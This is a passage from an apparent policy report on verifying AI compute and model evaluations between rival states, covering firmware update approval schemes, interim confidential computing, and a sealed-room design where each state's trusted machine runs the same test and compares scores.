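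The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that need approval from $k$ of $n$ parties. It also says that voluntary updates are not enough to enforce new rules, because an operator could choose not to install them. But if firmware expires and the states can't agree on the next version, every device locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. It also suggests numbering each update and extension, so that no approver could secretly sign two conflicting ones.

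With two states, the fraction that must approve an extension of the old version is hard to choose. If one state can extend it alone, that state can keep a flaw it knows how to exploit. If both have to agree, either can shut down all the devices by refusing. A short extension that either state could use once would give them time to negotiate and limit the harm from a known flaw.

Petrie and colleagues expect such hardware to take several years. In the meantime, they would use existing confidential computing with locks, seals and cameras, and have experts take sample chips apart to check them against the chip's design. They accept that this would not be fully trustworthy, because no international body would have watched the chips being made.

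In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rivals both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades on the same problem and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics. Cankaya instead proposes that each state rely on its own hardware and that the states compare results.

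Running M and E on separate chips, each trusted by the compartment's owner, can't protect both the weights and the questions unless something else stops the data from leaving. This setup protects the weights in M and the questions stored in E, but E has to send its questions to M, where a compromised chip could copy them. Moving M to the evaluator's hardware would expose the weights instead.

In Cankaya's design, that protection comes from a guarded site. He designed it to check what a rival's data centres have been computing, but the same arrangement could work for an evaluation:

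1. Each state brings a machine that it trusts to a sealed room. Both states guard the room and inspect the cables.
2. Both machines receive the weights and the questions and run the same test.
3. The machines compare their scores. If the scores differ, nothing leaves the room and the states investigate.
4. If they match, the score leaves through an optical cable. Simple glass splitters give each state a copy of the signal, so both can see exactly what went out.

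Each machine would hold the other state's secret, so neither machine could leave until both sides had seen its memory wiped or destroyed. A rigged machine could not change the score alone, but it could block the result by giving a wrong answer. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can also leak one bit of information, and proposes limiting the number of faults.

Uncompromised machines might also produce different results, as Li and colleagues found when they compared a GPU with a TDX processor. Cankaya points to Verde, a method that fixes the order of arithmetic so that different Nvidia GPUs give identical results. Two rivals would probably need this to work on chips from different makers, and should test it with a public model before either uses anything secret.
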